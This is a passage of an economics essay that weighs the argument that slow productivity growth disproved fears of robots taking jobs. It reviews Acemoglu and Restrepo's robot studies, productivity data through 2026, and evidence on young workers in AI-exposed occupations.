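A firm will use the robot whenever the cost saving, π, is above zero. The displacement effect is the same whatever the saving, but the productivity effect is proportional to π. Suppose a worker costs $20 for an hour's work. A robot that does it for $6 saves 70 percent, and a robot that does it for $19 saves 5 percent. Each replaces the worker, but the second leaves customers with hardly any extra money to spend on other things, so on this view it is the greater threat to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, called technologies like the second robot "so-so."

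So-so automation only partly answers the productivity argument, because it can explain slow productivity growth much better when robots push workers into other jobs than when they leave many people without work. Statisticians do not subtract a robot's cost when they calculate labor productivity. If the $19 robot replaces someone who never works again, and output stays the same, measured output per hour rises just as much as it would with the $6 robot. Productivity growth stays low if the worker moves to a less productive job, as in Avent's account. It also stays low if making and maintaining the robots takes nearly as many hours as they save, but then total employment hardly falls.

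### What industrial robots did to local jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo also produced the best-known evidence that robots had in fact reduced employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied industrial robots, meaning reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. Between 1993 and 2007 American firms added about one of these for every thousand workers. The study compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, by their exposure to robots:

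exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of local employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry nationally)

A zone full of car factories is much more exposed to robots than one full of hospitals. An American industry might buy robots for reasons that also affect its employment, such as falling sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology. They also checked that the exposed zones had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and adjusted for Chinese imports and the decline of routine office work.

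The table gives their estimates of the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. The local figures compare an exposed zone with one with no exposure.

| | 2017 working paper | 2020 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Local share of people in work | −0.37 points | −0.39 points |
| Local wages | −0.73% | −0.77% |
| National share of people in work | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.2 points |
| National wages | −0.25 to −0.5% | −0.42% |
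| Jobs lost nationally per robot | 3 to 5.6 | 3.3 |

The local estimates barely changed in three years, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred national estimate fell from 670,000 lost jobs to 400,000.

Mishel and Bivens had criticized the national figure in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, their Economic Policy Institute report of May 2017. They called the local estimates high-quality but considered the national effect small even if the estimate was right. Spread over 17 years, 670,000 lost jobs came to about 40,000 a year, or roughly 2 percent of the jobs the country had recently been adding each year. By their calculation, trade with China had eliminated four times as many jobs a year in the 2000s.

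Their more serious objection concerned the step from local to national losses. A comparison of zones can show that Detroit did worse than somewhere else, but not whether cheaper cars left families elsewhere with more to spend, or whether the robots' makers hired people in another state. To account for these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones. Mishel and Bivens objected that the model assumes perfectly competitive labor markets and full employment at the start and end of the period, so neither a shortage of spending nor a weakened union can affect the result. They admitted that more realistic assumptions might make the losses larger, for instance if robots shifted income to wealthy owners who save most of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo advised more caution about the national estimates than the local ones, and the later revision suggests they were right.

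Mishel and Bivens went too far in concluding that automation as a whole had been good for workers. They based this on Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding of no similar harm from computers and other equipment. But much of that equipment helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them, so the finding is weak evidence about machines that do replace them.

This exchange passed over the important result for the productivity argument. In the 2020 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that the robots that eliminated 400,000 jobs raised productivity in the industries that trade across zones by just 0.33 percent over the whole period, which is too little to detect in the national statistics. Even if output had not changed, losing 400,000 jobs out of roughly 140 million would have raised national productivity by only about 0.3 percent over 14 years. Machines can therefore take hundreds of thousands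 of jobs without visibly affecting productivity growth, though not tens of millions.

Their model also shows why some of the job losses would not affect productivity, however many there were. About two thirds of the fall in demand for labor in an exposed zone came from businesses such as shops, restaurants and builders, which lost customers when factory workers lost their pay. Output in these businesses fell along with hours. Stronger spending could in principle have saved many of these jobs, which is close to what Konczal and the Economic Policy Institute argued.

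When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the estimated local effect on employment was 40 percent smaller and the effect on wages 40 percent larger. They suggested that some people had gone back to work as wages fell. Avent's account predicts this, and the finding is probably the best evidence for it, though it concerns only one type of machine. Output per worker did rise in the industries that bought robots, as the productivity argument implies.

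### Fears about the future

By 2017 several people who had warned about automation had accepted the productivity evidence and shifted their worries to the future. In *The Great Tech Panic*, an essay for Wired, Surowiecki (2017) asked McAfee, Brynjolfsson's coauthor, about the productivity figures. McAfee conceded that low productivity growth "does slide in the face of the story we tell" about technological progress. He said he would now put less emphasis on the number of jobs and more on changes in the kinds of jobs available. He also thought the real impact of machine learning and self-driving vehicles was still years away.

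Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise thought that job losses had so far been limited because the United States had few robots, and that they would be much larger if robots spread as experts predicted. Mishel and Bivens dismissed this as speculation and said that nobody had explained why the future should differ from the past. It was fair to ask for a reason, but slow productivity growth before 2017 isn't a reason to expect the same in the future.

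Thompson, whose 2015 cover story Konczal had criticized, came closest to conceding the point. In *So, Where Are All Those Robots?* he accepted the case against a current automation crisis and doubted that automation was even a tertiary concern for the labor market of 2017. He still saw reason to worry, however, because he thought firms replace workers mainly in recessions. American manufacturers had added 4 million jobs during the expansions between 1969 and 2015 but cut more than that in the recessions. Statistics from the middle of a long recovery might therefore be reassuring only because of when they were collected.

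The jump in productivity in 2009 fits this pattern, but average growth for 2007–16 was low even with that jump included. Thompson expected the next recession to reveal more about the future of work than the recovery had.

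## How well has the argument held up since 2015?

The expansion Thompson was writing about lasted until early 2020, long enough to show that the jobs lost in the Great Recession had not gone for good. Official unemployment fell from 5.7 percent in January 2015 to about 3.5 percent at the end of 2019. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 77 percent to just over 80 percent, and yearly growth in hourly wages rose from about 2 percent to about 3 percent. Konczal was right that machines had not caused mass unemployment. Summers, who had doubted that full employment would do much for men aged 25 to 54, was too pessimistic, since the share of them without work fell from 16 percent to under 14 percent.

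These figures are better evidence on the point than productivity, because they measure employment directly. They don't refute Avent, who expected displaced workers to find jobs, but worse ones. Faster wage growth counts somewhat against his account, since he thought displaced workers would keep pay down. However, many states also raised their minimum wages in those years.

Thompson's recession came in 2020, but it was a poor test because a virus had caused the layoffs. Unemployment reached almost 15 percent that April and was back below 4 percent by early 2022, so employers had not used the slump to replace people permanently on any large scale. Measured productivity jumped and then fell back, which Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, considers mostly an illusion. It happened partly because the mix of people working changed. When restaurants and shops send their staff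 home, average output per hour rises because the people still at work are in more productive industries, and it falls again when the others return.

### Did scarce workers speed up productivity?

Konczal had suggested in June 2015 that employers facing weak, cheap labor had little reason to automate. If so, productivity growth should have risen as workers became scarce. In the late 2010s it did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts output per hour in nonfarm business at 120.0 in the second quarter of 2026, on a scale where 2017 is 100, and its average growth since late 2019 at 2.1 percent a year. The level in late 2019 must therefore have been

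120.0 / 1.021^6.5 ≈ 105

which means that productivity grew by roughly 2 percent a year between 2017 and the end of 2019. In the seven years to late 2016 it had grown by less than 0.7 percent a year, according to the figures then available. Employment and productivity growth picked up together, as Konczal's idea implies and as the idea of robots causing mass joblessness does not.

The next tight labor market fits less well. Employers struggled to fill jobs in 2021 and 2022, yet the same index implies productivity growth of only about 1.5 percent a year between late 2019 and early 2023. Growth sped up afterward, as hiring cooled. According to San Francisco Fed figures reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), productivity in the whole business sector grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with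 1.5 percent in 2005–2022 and 3.3 percent in 1996–2004.

A defender of Konczal could answer that equipment ordered during a labor shortage takes a year or two to raise productivity. The San Francisco Fed's breakdown gives this some support. Investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment together contributed 1.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. They therefore account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point speed-up. But the breakdown doesn't separate investment from more intensive use, and a firm that runs its existing machines harder has not automated anything. The breakdown also doesn't show why firms invested. Much of the recent spending has gone into data centers, which companies would probably have built even without a shortage of cashiers.

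Tight labor markets may also raise productivity without machines, by making it easier for workers to change jobs. Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, said in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that people usually change jobs for more money or a better fit for their skills, so both wages and productivity can suffer when few people move. Many workers changed jobs in 2021 and 2022, and some of the later productivity gain may come from those moves.

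Causation could also run the other way, since more productive firms may want more staff. The early 2000s don't fit Konczal's idea well, because productivity grew quickly in 2003 and 2004 while the job market was weak. The idea remains plausible, but a handful of episodes, one of them distorted by a pandemic, aren't enough to establish it.

### Productivity growth speeds up

By 2026, one could no longer dismiss fears of robots taking jobs just by pointing to slow productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures below, as published in August 2026, show productivity growth in nonfarm business in percent a year.

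| Period | Productivity | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019. The newer rate of 2.1 percent is clearly higher, but it only matches the average since 1947.

Brynjolfsson thought the change was larger and that AI was behind it. In a February 2026 Financial Times article, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026), he estimated that productivity grew roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice the 1.4 percent annual average he gave for the past decade. He reasoned from the same identity Konczal's side had used. The government had just cut its estimate of 2025 job growth by 403,000, to 181,000 according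 to Fortune (2026), while output still looked strong. The Decoder noted that he linked the improvement to his J-curve of delayed gains.

The official figures weaken the case for this estimate. The revision of 403,000 jobs is only about a quarter of one percent of American payroll jobs, so it adds about a quarter of a point to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson also relied on economic growth of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, but the bureau's August figures show nonfarm business output growing at a rate of just 1.3 percent in that quarter. The same figures show productivity growth of 2.1 percent for 2025, or 2.5 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

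His baseline of 1.4 percent annual growth is also a problem. The bureau's productivity index rose by 15.4 percent from 2017 to 2024, or 2.1 percent a year, the same rate as in 2025. On the official data, growth in 2025 continued a moderate improvement that had begun several years earlier, rather than taking off.

These figures will change again. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth. By August it had also raised its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Its first estimate for the second quarter was 1.4 percent, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gives a later figure of 2.1 percent.

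The newest release, on November 5, put third-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A single quarter means little when the rate has swung from 5.2 percent to 0.8 percent within half a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the more useful number, growth of 2.1 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026.

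### How much of it is due to AI?

The timing makes AI less likely to be the main cause of the faster productivity growth. Growth picked up in early 2023, only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most firms could have reorganized any work around it. It was also faster in 2024 than in 2025, although far more people were using AI by 2025. AI's contribution could still have grown over this period.

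Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued that employment, productivity and inflation figures still showed no sign of the new technology. He said the same of profit margins and earnings forecasts outside the seven giant technology companies that dominate the stock market. He was noncommittal about the J-curve, writing "Maybe not" in the note that Fortune quoted. His point about profits is useful because it does not depend on the productivity data. If companies across the economy were producing much more with fewer people, most would be more profitable, at least until competition brought down their prices.

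The Decoder raised a different doubt, that spending on AI infrastructure might explain the strong output. Building and equipping a data center adds to output before any customer has used AI to save work. AI can therefore help an economy grow without replacing any workers.

In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, economists at the San Francisco Fed tried to judge whether the faster growth will last. They used a regime-switching model, which treats the economy as moving between periods of slow and fast growth and estimates from the data which one it is in. The model compares labor productivity with multifactor productivity, and neither yet gives strong evidence of a new era. The economists were cautiously optimistic because the two measures had also diverged early in the 1990s boom, before the gains became unmistakable.

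Manufacturing is a useful check because it uses most of the industrial robots. According to the bureau's August release, manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.5 percent a year since late 2019, with output rising 0.2 percent a year and hours falling 0.3 percent. In the strong third quarter of 2026, it grew at a rate of 0.3 percent. The bureau measures output differently in manufacturing than in the rest of business, so the two can't be compared precisely, but factory robots can hardly explain the speedup in American productivity.

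### Does faster growth mean that machines are taking jobs?

Between 1947 and 1973, productivity grew faster than it has so far in the 2020s, and employment and wages rose. Fast productivity growth is therefore much weaker evidence for the mass replacement of workers than slow growth is against it.

By a rough calculation, slow productivity growth is stronger evidence against mass replacement of workers than fast growth is for it. Suppose mass replacement would produce fast growth 95 percent of the time. Without it, fast growth might still occur about 45 percent of the time, since the booms of 1947–73 and 1995–2004 make up nearly half of the years since 1947. Slow growth then divides the odds of mass replacement by 0.55/0.05, or 11, while fast growth multiplies them by 0.95/0.45, or about 2. The 95 percent is a guess, but any high figure gives a similar imbalance.

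The size of the growth matters too. Frey and Osborne's forecast can serve as a benchmark again. If 47 percent of work hours disappeared over 20 years while output grew at the recent 2.5 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by

1.025 / 0.53^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 5.8 percent a year

Actual growth since 2019 is well under half of that, so the productivity argument still counts against replacement on the scale people feared in 2015. But the simpler version of the argument, which relied on growth so weak that no calculation was needed, no longer works.

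The identity also doesn't explain why hours have grown so slowly. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace that hiring had been weak in 2026 and that the labor force was growing slowly. When few new people are looking for work, hours can stagnate even if machines haven't displaced anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* describes growth of only around half a percent. But layoffs were low, which would not be the case if employers were replacing large numbers of people, and Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, judged the labor market to be broadly in balance.

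### Young workers in exposed jobs

Even with few layoffs, AI could be making it harder for people to get hired. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026, updated in August). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

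Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by large language models. They then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| Aged 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
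| Aged 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

The last two rows give the headline result. Young people's employment stood at 0.89 of its starting level in exposed occupations and 1.10 in the others. The ratio is 0.81, so employment in the exposed group was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that gap comes from a fall in exposed jobs and the rest from growth elsewhere. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

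Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, classified by whether the request replaces a person's work or complements it. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complements them. This pattern is probably the strongest reason to suspect that AI contributed to the decline, because high interest rates or a glut of graduates would not obviously produce it.

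The case is still some way from proof, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues stressed. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education that occupations require, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and that sample includes few very small firms and only firms that stayed in it throughout. Earlier versions of the paper emphasized estimates adjusted for the fortunes of individual firms, which were 13 and then 16 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the unadjusted comparison, which is easier to understand, and report that the adjusted estimates are more sensitive to how they prepared the data. That sensitivity makes the exact size of the effect doubtful.

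Weak hiring in general could account for part of young workers' difficulties. According to a November caption on Marketplace's site, the hiring rate was about the same as in 2012 and 2013, when the original debate about robots began. When firms neither hire nor fire, people entering the job market suffer most. That would explain why young workers are doing worse than older workers, but not why they are doing so much worse in exposed occupations.

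The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, with little change in how many people leave their jobs. This bears on the weak point in Summers's cashier argument, because a firm that expects AI to do junior work soon can leave a vacancy unfilled at little risk. Job losses of this kind could come before any lasting gain in productivity. The ADP data can't show whether employers are responding to what they expect AI to do or to what it already does.

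In any case, the loss would barely change the national productivity figures. If young people in exposed occupations would otherwise have made up 4 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall is about 0.8 percent of total employment. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, none of these people found other work and output stayed the same, productivity growth would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points a year over three and a half years. The bureau's routine revisions are often larger.

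Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses in the economy as a whole, and they cited several other studies that reached the same result. In 2015, when productivity was growing slowly, Brynjolfsson was prominent among those who thought digital technology was hurting workers. In 2026 he argued that AI was finally raising productivity, while his payroll data showed total employment holding up. If he is right about both, the productivity gains have come without the mass joblessness that people once expected.

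### Who is getting the gains?

Pay has done worse than employment. The bureau's August release shows that hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, fell 0.1 percent over four quarters while productivity rose 2.2 percent. Labor's share of nonfarm business output was 52.9 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Cervi told Marketplace that workers did not seem to be benefiting from the strong growth.

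Summers's 2013 model of job-taking machines predicts this combination, and the productivity figures are weaker evidence against it than they were in 2015. But there are other explanations. Li pointed to high energy and goods prices, which pushed inflation to 3.7 percent in July 2026 and would have eroded wages even without AI. Firms with market power can also keep more of their earnings when workers lack bargaining power, which is closer to Konczal's own explanation of stagnant pay.

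Konczal does not appear to have published a later assessment of the productivity argument. In his post on Thompson's article, he asked who would own the machines, a question that does not depend on how fast productivity grows. The record low in labor's share makes that question more pressing than it was in 2015, even though most people still have jobs.
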